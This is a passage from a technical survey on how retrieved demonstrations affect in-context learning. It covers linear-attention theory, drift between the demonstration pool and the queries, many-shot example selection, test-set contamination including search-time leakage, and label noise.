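where $W$ is a table of *d* × *d* weights that training sets once. Demonstration $i$ counts in proportion to $x_q^\top W x_i$, which is larger for inputs that point the same way as the query. Nothing divides by the sum of those weights, as the denominator does in kernel regression, and that omission has large consequences for retrieved examples.

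Suppose *d* = 4, the rule is $\beta = (1, 2, 0, -1)$ and the query is $x_q = (1, 1, 1, 1)$, so the right answer is 2. Let the prompt contain eight examples spread evenly, each with 2 or −2 in one position and 0 elsewhere. The sum of $x_i y_i$ is then $8\beta$, so the linear predictor gives exactly 2 when $W$ is one-eighth of the identity. If the prompt instead contains eight copies of the query, each correctly labelled 2, the same $W$ gives 8, four times the right answer, because every example points in the query's direction and their contributions add up. Averaging the labels would give exactly 2, as would the linear predictor if training had made $W$ four times smaller.

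Li, Rawat and Oymak (2024), in *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation*, worked out what happens when training does set $W$ for retrieved examples. They draw each demonstration's input as a mixture of the query and random variation:

$$x_i = \alpha\, x_q + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\, g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is random, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 1 (identical to it). When $\alpha$ is small and *d* is large, the lowest error that the predictor can reach is about

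$$d + \sigma^2 - \frac{\kappa n d}{\kappa n + d + \sigma^2}, \qquad \kappa = \alpha^2 d + 1$$

This is the formula for random examples with *n* replaced by $\kappa n$, so each retrieved example has the same effect as $\kappa$ random ones. With *d* = 100 and $\alpha$ = 0.1, a barely noticeable similarity, $\kappa$ is 2 and the prompt needs half as many examples. The gain comes from the high dimension, because even a slight tilt towards the query is much more than random inputs usually have in 100 dimensions.

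Li and colleagues also give an exact formula for the error at any $\alpha$. With *d* = 20, no label noise and 20 random examples, the error is 0.51 times that of a predictor that always answers zero. With 20 examples at $\alpha$ = 0.6, it is 0.14, which would take about 129 random examples to match. With unlimited examples, the error falls to zero if they are random but levels off at about 0.07 if they are at $\alpha$ = 0.6, because one fixed $W$ cannot suit both long and short queries when the examples cluster around each query. To check the theory, Li and colleagues trained one-layer attention models at *d* = 20, and the measured errors followed the formula for $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.6.

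### When more retrieved examples stop helping

Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025) analysed the same predictor in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning* and reached a more pessimistic result. They trained it on one kind of prompt and tested it on another.

During training, each prompt contains *k* ordinary examples drawn at random. (The paper calls this number *m*, but here *m* is the size of the pool.) The best weights for such prompts are $W = I/(k+d+1)$, where $I$ is the identity. At test time the prompt contains *k* ordinary examples and *n* retrieved ones, and the weights stay the same except that they are multiplied by $k/(k+n)$ to account for the longer prompt. A retrieved input is the query plus a random offset with variance $\delta^2$ in each direction. Its answer follows the same rule $\beta$ as the query's, with noise of variance $\sigma_r^2$.

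The expected error splits into a variance term, a squared-bias term and $\sigma^2$. The last is noise in the query's own answer that no predictor could remove, so the first two make up the excess risk. When every retrieved example has the same noise and lies close to the query, Guo and colleagues show that, apart from constant factors,

$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{d\,k\,\sigma^2 + d^2 n\,\sigma_r^2}{(k+n)^2}, \qquad \text{bias}^2 \approx \lVert\beta\rVert^2\left[\frac{d}{k} + d^2\left(\frac{n}{k+n}\right)^2\right]$$

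The variance falls towards zero as *n* grows, as it does with ordinary examples, but the second part of the bias rises from zero towards $d^2\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ as retrieved examples come to dominate the prompt. This produces the plateau, where further retrieved examples have almost no effect and the error stays high.

The loss plateaus at a high level. Guo and colleagues also give the exact loss, and the table below shows its values for *d* = 20, *k* = 50, no label noise and retrieved inputs identical to the query. A predictor that always answers zero would have an error of 1.

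| Retrieved examples added to 50 random ones | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 101 |
| Unlimited | 232 |

One retrieved example improves the prediction, a second cancels the improvement, and with ten the prediction is far worse than if the model had ignored the prompt. The prediction overshoots for the same reason as in the example with four numbers, where copies of the query all push the answer in the same direction but $W$ is suited to examples that are spread out. Adding unlimited random examples instead would have lowered the error from 0.30 to 0.09.

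This agrees with the paper's formula for the best number of retrieved examples, which is of the order of

$$n^* \approx 1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{d\,\lVert\beta\rVert^2} - \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\lVert\beta\rVert^2}$$

The best number of retrieved examples rises slightly when the ordinary examples are noisier and falls when the retrieved ones are noisier. It does not grow with *k*. The benefit of retrieving this number of examples instead of none shrinks in proportion to $1/k^2$. In the setting of the table, one retrieved example reduces the error by 0.087 when there are 50 ordinary examples and by 0.0016 when there are 500.

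Li and colleagues found that retrieved examples multiply the usefulness of the prompt, but Guo and colleagues found that using more than about one hurts predictions. The difference in training explains nearly all of this disagreement. The next table uses the exact formulas from both papers, again with *d* = 20 and no label noise.

| Examples in the prompt | Examples that set $W$ | Error with 20 of them | Error with unlimited |
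|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.51 | 0 |
| Similar to the query ($\alpha$ = 0.6) | Similar to the query | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Identical to the query | Identical to the query | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Identical to the query, plus 50 random | Random | 17 | 232 |

Identical examples give an error of 0.08 when $W$ has been trained for them, and an error hundreds of times larger when it hasn't. A small plateau remains in both cases because the same fixed $W$ is used for every query. In Guo and colleagues' result, the height of the plateau comes from freezing $W$ after training on random examples.

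The overshoot also depends on the Gaussian inputs, which spread the training examples evenly over all *d* directions. It is roughly a factor of *d*, so it would be smaller if the inputs varied in only a few directions. Attention in working language models also converts its scores into weights that add up to 1, as in the kernel formula, and a layer that averaged labels with such weights would answer correctly from any number of correct copies. The plateau therefore shows a risk for predictors that are not prepared for retrieved examples, but it is poor evidence about how many demonstrations a language model can use.

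### Noise that grows with distance

So far every retrieved example has been equally reliable. Guo and colleagues then let reliability decline down the list. In their first version, the squared distance from the query to the $i$-th retrieved example and the variance of the noise in its answer both grow as $i^q$. The larger $q$ is, the faster the examples become distant and noisy.

For large *n*, the variance part of the error scales as $n^{2q-1}$, so it shrinks when $q$ is below 1/2, stays level at 1/2 and grows without limit above it. The bias part grows as $n^{2q}$, so it diverges for any positive $q$. In the second version, each answer has either small or large noise, and large noise becomes more likely with distance. Because the noise is now bounded, the variance diverges only when $q$ is above 1. The bias depends only on the distances, so it is unchanged, and the total error still diverges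 for any positive $q$.

If a pool is spread evenly over $D$ directions, the number of stored inputs within a given radius grows as the radius to the power $D$, so $q = 2/D$. For the star ratings, which lie along a line, $q$ is 2. In 20 directions it is 0.1, so distance grows very slowly with rank. A real list ends when it has used up the pool, and by then it is an ordinary sample of the pool. The formulas let distances grow without limit, so that eventually the retrieved examples lie farther from the query than random ones would. The divergence is meaningful only well before that point.

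Lad and Hao (2026), in *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation*, asked whether the noise or the predictor was responsible. They gave the same distance-growing noise to two methods. One was linear attention with equal fixed weights, $\hat{y}_q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_q^\top x_i)\,y_i$. The other was ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a straight-line rule, which accounts for how the inputs are spread. The squared bias of the attention formula grew as $n^{2q}$, even when every retrieved example followed the right rule. The part of the least-squares error that comes from noisy answers fell as

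$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2 (q+1)^2}{2q+1} \cdot \frac{1}{n}$$

for every $q$. Faster-growing noise only raises the constant, to 1.33*d*σ² when $q$ is 1 and 1.8*d*σ² when $q$ is 2. In simulations with *d* = 20, both methods followed their formulas, and reweighting the examples by reliability made the attention formula stable again.

The same contrast appears in the star ratings. Instead of averaging the neighbours' ratings, the system could fit a line through them and extend it to the query. With three neighbours, the line's error would be 0.58, compared with 0.123 for the average, because three noisy points determine a line poorly. With ten neighbours, the line's error would fall to 0.117 while the average's would rise to 0.328, and with 20 the errors would be 0.054 for the line and 1.115 for the average.

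The comparison unfairly favors least squares because the data follow a straight line however far they are from the query, which is not guaranteed for tasks like judging film reviews. Lad and Hao also studied an untrained attention layer, and leave open whether training could teach it to reweight examples. Still, their comparison points to equal weighting as the cause of the divergence, and suggests that a predictor able to discount poor examples could tolerate many more of them.

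### Tests on factual questions

Guo and colleagues also tested two language models designed to work with retrieved text, ATLAS (2022) and RAVEN (2023). They used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and 1,000 from TriviaQA. Each prompt contained between 4 and 40 items, which were either solved questions from the training data or Wikipedia passages. To save computation, they drew the passages from a random tenth of Wikipedia.

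Retrieved items did better than random solved questions at every prompt length. But half of the retrieved items were solved questions and half were passages, so the result does not isolate the benefit of retrieving demonstrations. A second comparison tested the two types separately. With retrieved solved questions alone, accuracy rose sharply with the first few and later fell. Guo and colleagues place the change at about 20 examples on Natural Questions and about 10 on TriviaQA. With passages alone, accuracy rose slowly but steadily. In short prompts, solved questions gave higher accuracy than passages.

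When the total was fixed at 10, 16 or 22 items, accuracy rose and then fell as the share of solved questions increased. The best share varied with the model and the dataset.

Guo and colleagues explain this by the density of the pool. Only a few training questions resemble any given query, so the list soon includes irrelevant ones, whereas Wikipedia has many relevant passages on most subjects. This is plausible, and the star-rating example behaves the same way when its pool becomes denser. But they did not vary the size of either collection, so they did not test the explanation directly. Answer copying may also account for part of the early gain on Natural Questions, as it probably did for GPT-3.

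The link to their theory is looser than they suggest. They treat the passages as examples with uniform noise, but under uniform noise their formulas predict that error rises after about one retrieved example, while the passages kept helping up to 40. The rise and fall with solved questions fits the formulas for growing noise, but it fits a simple weighted average without the overshoot just as well. Both language models are also several generations old, and their drop after 10 or 20 examples is weak evidence about models that can read thousands.

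### Hundreds of examples

The choice of examples could matter less in long prompts. Suppose the website draws its demonstrations at random from the pool of 10,000 reviews. A set of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing at least one of the ten reviews nearest to the query, and a set of 1,000 has about a 65% chance. If the model gives the nearest reviews the most weight, a large random set works more like a retrieved one. When *n* reaches *m*, the prompt includes every review in the pool, so random and retrieved sets are the same.

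A fixed random set also takes less computation, because the computer can process it once and reuse the stored result for every query, whereas a freshly retrieved set requires new processing each time. Golchin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, give this as one reason why many systems with long prompts use random sets. Another is that other selection methods perform about the same at that scale. The paper proposes two methods that keep most of the saving. One adds a few demonstrations similar to the query to a large stored set of random ones. The other replaces the random ones with examples chosen to represent clusters of the test inputs. On Gemini Pro and Flash, both methods consistently beat random selection and did at least as well as the best selection method, with as little as a tenth of the computation.

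*Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) compared random and selected sets. Gradient matching selects examples that would change a model's weights in roughly the same direction as training on the whole pool. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B on four tests, three of which (MNLI, BREAK and SMCalFlow) appeared above. In the fourth, HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible ending to a short description.

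| Demonstrations | MNLI | HellaSwag | BREAK | SMCalFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 random | 61.57 | 86.58 | 36.67 | 38.23 |
| 128 selected | 77.29 | 87.68 | 37.07 | 40.16 |
| 1,024 random | 55.08 | 77.64 | 42.08 | 52.67 |

The effects of selection and quantity varied widely by task. On MNLI, selecting 128 examples added nearly 16 points, while using eight times as many random ones lowered the score by 6.5. On SMCalFlow, selection added only 1.9 points, while the additional examples added 14.4. That makes sense because SMCalFlow commands have many possible structures, and a larger set covers more of them. The 0.4-point gain on BREAK is smaller than the standard deviation between random sets (0.6). At 1,024 examples, selected sets still did better than random ones on all four tests, though generally by less than at 128.

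An ideal weighted average would avoid the loss on MNLI and HellaSwag, because it could give unhelpful examples almost no weight. *Refract ICL* (2025) found similar losses in models with short, long and very long context windows, the last being Gemini 1.5 Pro. Adding examples without choosing them carefully could lower performance even in the longest prompts, so a model with room for a thousand demonstrations evidently cannot be relied on to ignore the bad ones.

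Evidence from 2026 shows that the benefit of choosing examples close to the query depends on the kind of task. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) used a Mistral model to detect illicit promotions, a yes-or-no classification task. Choosing examples by shared words or embedding similarity beat random choice at almost every prompt size. The gap was largest with eight examples or fewer, where random sets gave unstable results, but it remained substantial with more.

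Chung, Liu and colleagues (*Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, May 2026) gave models up to 128 demonstrations, chosen in one of three ways: the most similar to each query, the least similar, or an ordinary set chosen without retrieval. They averaged the results over five models with between 7 and 14 billion weights. On BANKING77, which involves sorting messages from bank customers into 77 categories, the most similar examples consistently beat the least similar. On geometry, number theory and a test about detective stories, where the demonstrations included worked reasoning, the most similar examples were consistently worse than both the least similar ones and the ordinary set.

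Chung and colleagues attribute the reversal to what similarity measures. Two messages about a lost card usually belong in the same category, so a close match in wording is a good guide to the label. But two geometry problems about triangles can need entirely different methods, so a set of similar problems may offer conflicting steps. In terms of the kernel formula, questions that are close together need not have answers that are close together. The bias in the star-rating example is small only because nearby reviews have nearby ratings.

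More examples could still help on these tasks. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.18% with 16 worked examples to 73.07% with 128, and it wrote 24% less reasoning of its own before answering. Models without such a mode gave unstable results, and worked solutions often lowered their accuracy. More examples therefore seem to help on reasoning tasks for some reason other than providing a closer match, which may be why a random or deliberately varied set is good enough.

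Chung and colleagues tested the effect of example order by shuffling the same set five times and measuring how much accuracy varied. On classification tasks, the variation was small with many examples, as earlier studies had found. On reasoning tasks, it grew with the number of examples, for models with and without a reasoning mode. Their method of arranging examples so that each leads smoothly to the next added up to 5.42 points on a mathematics test with 64 examples. A weighted average of answers could not produce this effect, because it is the same in any order.

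## The corpus that demonstrations are drawn from

The formulas for linear attention assume that every stored example follows the same rule as the query. Real pools often break that assumption. For example, the film website's pool would break it if the site bought 10,000 reviews from the critics who count slowness as a fault and used them to predict the labels of its own readers, who do not.

Zhu and colleagues model this situation by treating the pool and the queries as two populations, P and Q, which can differ by covariate shift, posterior drift or both. They bound the error that each kind of difference can add.

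### Where the pool's labels are reliable

Let $\eta_P(x)$ be the probability that the pool labels an input $x$ positive, and $\eta_Q(x)$ the probability that "positive" is the right answer for a query with that input. The further either number is from one half, the clearer the answer. Relative signal strength (RSS) compares the two distances:

$$\text{RSS}(x) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\eta_P(x) - \frac{1}{2}}{\eta_Q(x) - \frac{1}{2}}\right)$$

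The measure comes from *Label Noise* (2024), an earlier paper by Zhu and three co-authors on learning from wrong labels. Take a review that 80% of the website's readers would call positive:

| Critics who call it positive | RSS | What the critics' labels show |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.5 | The readers' answer, more clearly than the readers' own labels |
| 80% | 1 | The readers' answer, equally clearly |
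| 65% | 0.5 | The readers' answer, half as clearly |
| 40% | 0 | The opposite answer |

RSS is also zero for any input that the pool could never contain.

Three numbers then describe how well a pool suits its queries. (The κ and λ here are unrelated to those in earlier formulas.) κ is the lowest RSS at which an input still counts as reliable, and ε is an upper limit on the share of queries that fall below that threshold. λ limits the covariate shift, so no kind of input may be more than λ times as common among the queries as in the pool, or the reverse. If RSS is at least 0.5 for 95% of the reviews that readers send in, then κ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05. If comedies are 20% of the queries and 10% of the pool, λ is at least 2. Random labelling errors that affect fewer than half of the labels lower κ and leave ε at zero, because they weaken the critics' majority without reversing it.

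### From the pool's error to the queries' error

For any predictor, Zhu and colleagues prove that

$$\text{excess risk on the queries} \le \varepsilon + \frac{\lambda}{\kappa} \times \text{excess risk on the pool}$$

where the excess risk on the pool is what the predictor would have if its queries came from the pool's population and the critics' labels counted as right.

The proof considers one input at a time. For the review that 80% of readers call positive, answering "positive" is wrong 20% of the time and answering "negative" is wrong 80% of the time, so the worse answer adds 60 percentage points of error. If 65% of critics call the review positive, the same mistake adds 30 points by the critics' labels. The ratio of the two increases is 2, which equals 1/κ, and no reliable input has a worse ratio. The factor λ allows for inputs where mistakes add more error being more common among the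 queries. For unreliable inputs, the proof assumes the largest possible error, one full point per query, which adds ε to the limit. With ε = 0.05, κ = 0.5, λ = 2 and an excess risk of 0.01 on the pool, the limit is 0.09. Even a predictor that was perfect by the critics' standards could be 0.05 away from the best possible answer for readers.

A second result is that some of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose two websites use the same pool, in which the critics' labels are split evenly for a share ε of the queries. The right answer to all of those queries is "positive" on one website and "negative" on the other. A predictor that learns only from the pool makes the same predictions for both, so any of those queries it gets right on one website it gets wrong on the other. Its excess risk is therefore at least ε/2 on at least one of them.

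This is a worst case, and many pools with the same ε would do less damage. The result also covers only what a predictor can learn from the pool. A language model also has a prior, which may lean towards the right website if its training text included many ordinary readers' opinions. Zhu and colleagues' proof implies that there would still be some other website on which that prior was wrong.

### Retrieved examples against random ones from the right source

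Suppose the website could instead ask its own readers to label *n* random reviews and use those as demonstrations for every query. Their labels would have no posterior drift, but few of them would resemble any given query. Zhu and colleagues compare the two options for a predictor that takes a majority vote among neighbours. Their result depends on two properties of the task:

- The smoothness exponent *a* describes how slowly the answer changes between neighbouring inputs. If one averages $\eta$ over the nearest share *s* of the population, the average differs from the value at the query by at most about $s^a$.
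- The margin exponent *b* describes how rare close calls are. The share of queries for which $\eta_Q$ is within *t* of one half is at most about $t^b$.

Apart from constant factors, and with a large enough pool, the bounds on excess risk are

$$\text{random: } n^{-\frac{b+1}{2}\cdot\frac{2a}{2a+1}} \qquad \text{retrieved: } \varepsilon + n^{-\frac{b+1}{2}}$$

With *a* = *b* = 1 they become $n^{-2/3}$ and $\varepsilon + 1/n$. The table sets every constant to 1, so it shows only the shape of the trade-off.

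| *n* | Random, readers' labels | Retrieved, no drift | Largest ε at which retrieval keeps the lower bound | Pool size needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.397 | 0.250 | 0.147 | 8 |
| 16 | 0.157 | 0.0625 | 0.095 | 64 |
| 64 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.047 | 512 |
| 256 | 0.0248 | 0.0039 | 0.021 | 4,096 |

Both bounds come from balancing bias against variance, as in the star-rating example. A vote among the *k* nearest of *n* random examples covers a share *k*/*n* of the population, so its bias is about *k*/*n*, while its random error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$. The two are equal when $k = n^{2/3}$, so the vote should use about 6 of 16 examples or 40 of 256. A vote that is off by *t* gives the wrong answer only on queries within about *t* of an even split. These make up a share of about *t* of all queries, and the wrong answer raises the chance of error on each by about *t*, so the excess risk is about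 $t^2$, or $1/k$. A retriever supplies *n* examples that are all close, so the vote can use all of them and the excess risk is about $1/n$.

The pool must be large enough to keep the bias of the retrieved demonstrations below their random error. The *n* nearest of *m* stored examples cover a share *n*/*m* of the population, so their bias is about *n*/*m*. This stays below the random error of $1/\sqrt{n}$ when *m* is at least $n^{1.5}$. In a smaller pool, the bias exceeds the random error and grows with *n*. A pool of 10,000 reviews therefore supports at most about 464 demonstrations. If the bias is instead about $(n/m)^a$, the pool has to grow as $n^{1+1/(2a)}$.

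That exponent can be very large because *a* is roughly the task's ordinary smoothness divided by the number of dimensions in which inputs vary. With ordinary smoothness 1 and ten dimensions, *a* is 0.1 and the pool must grow as $n^6$, which is about 17 million stored examples for 16 demonstrations. Text embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, though texts on one subject probably vary in far fewer, so the theory doesn't give a usable pool size for a language task.

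With *b* = 1, no shift and a margin constant of 1, the exact bound for retrieval is 72/*n*. Excess risk cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until *n* passes 72. A lower upper bound also does not prove that a method is better. The comparison gives reason to expect that retrieval helps most in short prompts and tolerates less drift as prompts grow, but the sizes of these effects have to be measured experimentally.

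### Tests on artificial data

Zhu and colleagues first generated data whose true answers they knew. Each input was a number between −1 and 1, and the chance of a positive label rose and fell in waves across that range. Even the best possible predictor was wrong 34.7% of the time. They tested the majority vote and TabPFN, a model that predicts labels for table rows from labelled rows in its context. To create posterior drift, they reversed the pool's label probabilities on a share ε of the inputs.

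With no drift and a pool of 100,000, the vote behaved much as the theory predicts. As *n* rose from 16 to 256, its excess risk with random examples fell from 0.128 to 0.020, and $n^{-2/3}$ scaling predicts 0.020. With retrieved examples it fell from 0.023 to 0.002, and $1/n$ scaling predicts 0.0014. The results also fit the pool-size rule. With 64 retrieved examples, the vote's excess risk was 0.109 for a pool of 256, 0.019 for a pool of 512 (which is $64^{1.5}$) and about 0.008 for much larger pools.

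Retrieval tolerated more drift than the table above suggests. It stayed ahead of random examples until ε reached about 0.4 at *n* = 16 and about 0.08 at *n* = 512. The main reason is probably that the bound adds a full point of error for each unreliable query, while the labels here were so noisy that a wrong answer added only 0.31 on average. In a second test with noise-free labels, each wrong answer did add a full point. With four demonstrations and inputs of eight numbers, TabPFN's error with retrieved examples rose from 8.2% without drift to 49.6% at ε = 0.5 and 91.8% at ε = 1, while its error with random examples stayed around 40%.

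TabPFN and the vote gave similar results on most of these tests, which Zhu and colleagues take as support for modelling in-context learning as a vote among neighbours. The vote was a poor model of TabPFN on the noise-free test, where a straight boundary separated positive and negative inputs, so a predictor could work out one rule and apply it everywhere. With inputs of 16 numbers and 256 random examples, TabPFN was wrong 6.7% of the time and the vote 13.8%. Retrieval lowered the vote's error to 4.1% but TabPFN's only to 6.2%. A language model resembles a vote even less, because it also has a prior and receives an instruction. The theory covers only two-way classification, so it doesn't apply to worked solutions or generated text.

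### Pools from another domain or language

A website with no labelled film reviews might use product reviews instead, which would probably introduce both kinds of difference. Product reviews discuss topics such as batteries and delivery times, which is covariate shift. Some words also express a different sentiment in product reviews, which is posterior drift. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a plot but a complaint about a car's steering.

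In GPT-3's IMDB test, the demonstrations came from a different film-review dataset, so the mismatch was mild. Choosing similar demonstrations still helped, but the test had no pool of labelled IMDB reviews for comparison, so it doesn't show how much accuracy was lost by using the other dataset.

Retrieving demonstrations from another language can keep the labels accurate but make relevant examples harder to find. Zhu and colleagues cite XRICL (2022), a system that retrieves examples across languages to turn questions into database commands. The right command does not depend on the language of the question, so an English example can serve a Chinese question with no posterior drift. But the two share almost no words, so BM25 would find nothing useful. In the theory, λ would be infinite because a pool of English questions never contains a Chinese one. An embedding network that places translations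 close together can fix this retrieval problem, but its quality then limits how useful the pool is. For sentiment, the labels may drift as well if people in one country use the word "fine" more positively than people in another.

### One rater's labels or everyone's

The test on real labels uses the sentiment dataset with about 40% disagreement between raters, who chose from a five-point scale. The training part contains 59,235 ratings by 1,481 people, with at most 40 from each. For each of 878 people in the test part, the model had to predict that person's rating of a sentence.

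Zhu and colleagues gave the retriever four different pools: the person's own ratings, those plus the ratings of 100 other people (about 4,000 in total), everyone's ratings, and everyone's except the person's own. For comparison, they used random examples from the person's own ratings. The prompt did not show who gave each rating. The table gives Qwen3.5-4B's error rates in per cent.

| *n* | Random, own ratings | Retrieved, own ratings | Retrieved, own plus 100 people | Retrieved, everyone | Retrieved, everyone else |
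|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.8 | 26.3 | 26.5 | 53.5 | 63.3 |
| 8 | 48.1 | 16.9 | 22.5 | 50.4 | 62.8 |
| 16 | 34.8 | 9.8 | 16.2 | 49.1 | 61.5 |
| 32 | 11.7 | 7.2 | 14.2 | 48.0 | 61.9 |

At *n* = 32, a pool of 40 ratings from the person whose ratings were being predicted beat a pool nearly 1,500 times larger by 41 points. More examples barely helped when the pool mixed everyone's labels, as the theory predicts when the error is a bias. A stronger model, Qwen3.5-27B, did not help with the mixed pool either. With four examples, it was wrong 11.8% of the time when they came from the person's own ratings, less than half the smaller model's rate, but 52.2% of the time when they came from everyone's ratings and 61.9% when they came from everyone except that person. Zhu and colleagues conclude that pooling all available data is not a safe default.

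The low error rates in the own-ratings columns are hard to believe, however. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models on the same ratings, with a learned embedding for each rater, and their best model was still wrong 30.2% of the time, compared with 7.2% for a 4-billion-weight model given 32 examples. The error rate with random examples also falls almost linearly, by about 1.5 points for each added example from the fourth to the thirty-second, whereas learning normally slows as examples accumulate.

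Copies of the test items would produce much the same pattern. If a person's 40 stored ratings include the test sentence with that person's rating of it, *n* random examples contain the answer with probability *n*/40. If the model copies the answer when it is present and errs 60% of the time otherwise, its error rate is $0.6(1 - n/40)$, or 54%, 48%, 36% and 12% for prompts with 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples. The measured rates are 53.8%, 48.1%, 34.8% and 11.7%. A retriever would find the copy almost every time, which would explain why retrieval did so well with only four or eight examples. The fit is not perfect, because the smaller model still erred on 26.3% of queries with four retrieved examples, when the copy should have been among them. Zhu and colleagues do not describe a check for repeated sentences, and comparing the training and test files would settle the question.

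If the copies are there, the experiment still shows that other people's labels predict one person's badly, since the model was wrong more than 60% of the time when it had only those labels, but it does not show how well 40 matched ratings would work for a new sentence. The advantage of the small matched pool could be much smaller than 41 points, and random examples could overtake retrieved ones at quite different prompt sizes.

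There is also evidence of drift between raters in Go Emotions, a dataset where annotators mark the emotion in a text. Deng and colleagues gave a text classifier a learned embedding for each annotator, and its accuracy on this dataset rose from 63.0% to 70.0%. That would not happen if annotators differed only by random slips. The gain disappeared for annotators who were not in the training data (62.0%, compared with 62.9% for the text alone).

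People with unusual opinions probably lose the most when demonstrations come from a pool of many people's labels. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms that predict individual people's ratings on 46 datasets. The algorithms did better on annotators who tended to agree with others, but not significantly worse on those who had supplied fewer ratings. None of the algorithms was a language model reading demonstrations, but a retriever that draws on everyone's labels should have the same weakness, since most of the demonstrations it returns will reflect the majority's view.

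### When the pool contains the test question

Copies of test items are common in the datasets that researchers use to test retrieval. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) examines three datasets of factual questions. For each of 1,000 test questions per dataset, annotators looked through up to 50 training questions with similar answers and marked any that asked the same thing. Software counted how many test answers also appeared in the training data.

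| Dataset | Test questions with a duplicate in the training part | Test answers that occur in the training part |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

The duplicates are mostly trivial variants. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" differs from a training question by a single word. Demonstrations are usually drawn from the training set, so these duplicates can be retrieved as demonstrations.

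Lewis and colleagues measured how accurate copying alone can be. For each test question, they found the nearest training question and returned its stored answer, without generating any text. This method answered 26.7% of Natural Questions test questions correctly. Its accuracy was 69.4% on test questions with a duplicate in the training set and zero on those whose answers did not occur there. The duplicates therefore accounted for about 23 of the 26.7 percentage points.

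By the same arithmetic, duplicates could account for GPT-3's whole gain from retrieval on Natural Questions. If retrieval only raised accuracy on the duplicated third of the questions, from 28.6% (GPT-3's score with random examples) to 69.4%, the total would rise by 13.3 points, close to the measured gain of 13.0. This estimate is rough, because the duplicated questions are probably popular ones that GPT-3 already answered better than average. Still, the experiment provides little evidence that similar questions help when none of them is a duplicate.

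A duplicate of the query in the corpus isn't a problem outside of testing. For example, a help desk that receives the same question every day should look up the answer it gave yesterday.

Systems that search the open web draw on a pool that nobody has checked, so they may retrieve the very test questions they are being evaluated on. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han et al., 2025) was the first paper to formally describe this problem, according to *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), and it detected contamination by looking for visits to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many test sets. Wang and colleagues looked more broadly, using six sets of medical questions. They recorded when an agent's search results pointed to a copy of the test, when a page it opened contained the question, and when the page also contained the answer. A language model judged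 whether an answer was exposed. On one set, where human annotators checked its judgments, it found 83.3% of the exposed answers and had no false positives.

Leakage varied widely between question sets. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent (Tongyi DeepResearch) opened a page with the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. In the turns where that happened, its current answer was right 19% of the time before it read the page and 79% one turn later. On MedXpertQA, a newer and harder set, answers leaked for about 1% of questions.

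Leakage raises the total score by less than these figures suggest, because the agent would have got many of the leaked questions right anyway. On MedMCQA its accuracy was 87.3% overall and works out at 84.9% on the questions whose answers had not leaked, so leakage may have added about 2.4 points. The largest inflation Wang and colleagues report is 4 points, on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the agent's overall accuracy (24.83%) and its accuracy on questions where the search never pointed to a copy of the test (20.78%). However, the agent found an answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. The rest of the gap may only reflect a difference in difficulty between the two groups of questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA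 questions, but it scored 97% without searching and 99% with it, so leakage could add little.

Leakage can still occur when the search is limited to curated sources. Valyu, a commercial agent that appears to search such sources, including the medical archive PubMed, had no leaks on the same 100 questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

A test question copied into the retrieval pool affects predictions more than one copied into a model's training text. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained dozens of language models on text that included between zero and several hundred copies of a mathematics test. Scores on the test improved sharply at around 100 copies. A retriever needs only one copy, because it looks for the stored item closest to the query, and an exact copy is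 the closest possible match.

A fixed pool is at least easy to clean before a test, by deleting the stored items that repeat a test item, but a filter that compares wording will miss some of them. When Lewis and colleagues checked 100 of their duplicate pairs by hand, 81 differed by only a word or two, 14 were looser paraphrases, and five took real understanding of the language to recognise. They therefore scored duplicated and new questions separately. The best system they tested on Natural Questions was right 51.4% of the time overall, but only 34.5% of the time when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in the training set.

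## Wrong labels among the retrieved examples

In the theory of Zhu and colleagues, a vote over enough neighbours is robust to random labelling mistakes in fewer than half of the pool. But a prompt often holds only a few examples, which the retriever picks because they are closest to the query. The harm to the prediction depends on how many of those labels are wrong and how much weight the model gives each one.

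### Counting the votes and weighing them

Suppose the model takes a majority vote of five examples, and each one independently carries the query's right answer with probability *p*. The vote is right when at least three of the five are:

$$P(\text{vote right}) = \sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{5-j}$$

| *p* | Vote of 5 right | Vote of 25 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.942 | 0.9996 |
| 0.6 | 0.683 | 0.846 |
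| 0.4 | 0.317 | 0.154 |

When one label in five is wrong, a majority vote among the retrieved labels is more reliable than any single label. Adding examples helps when *p*, the probability that a label is correct, is above one half and hurts when it is below.

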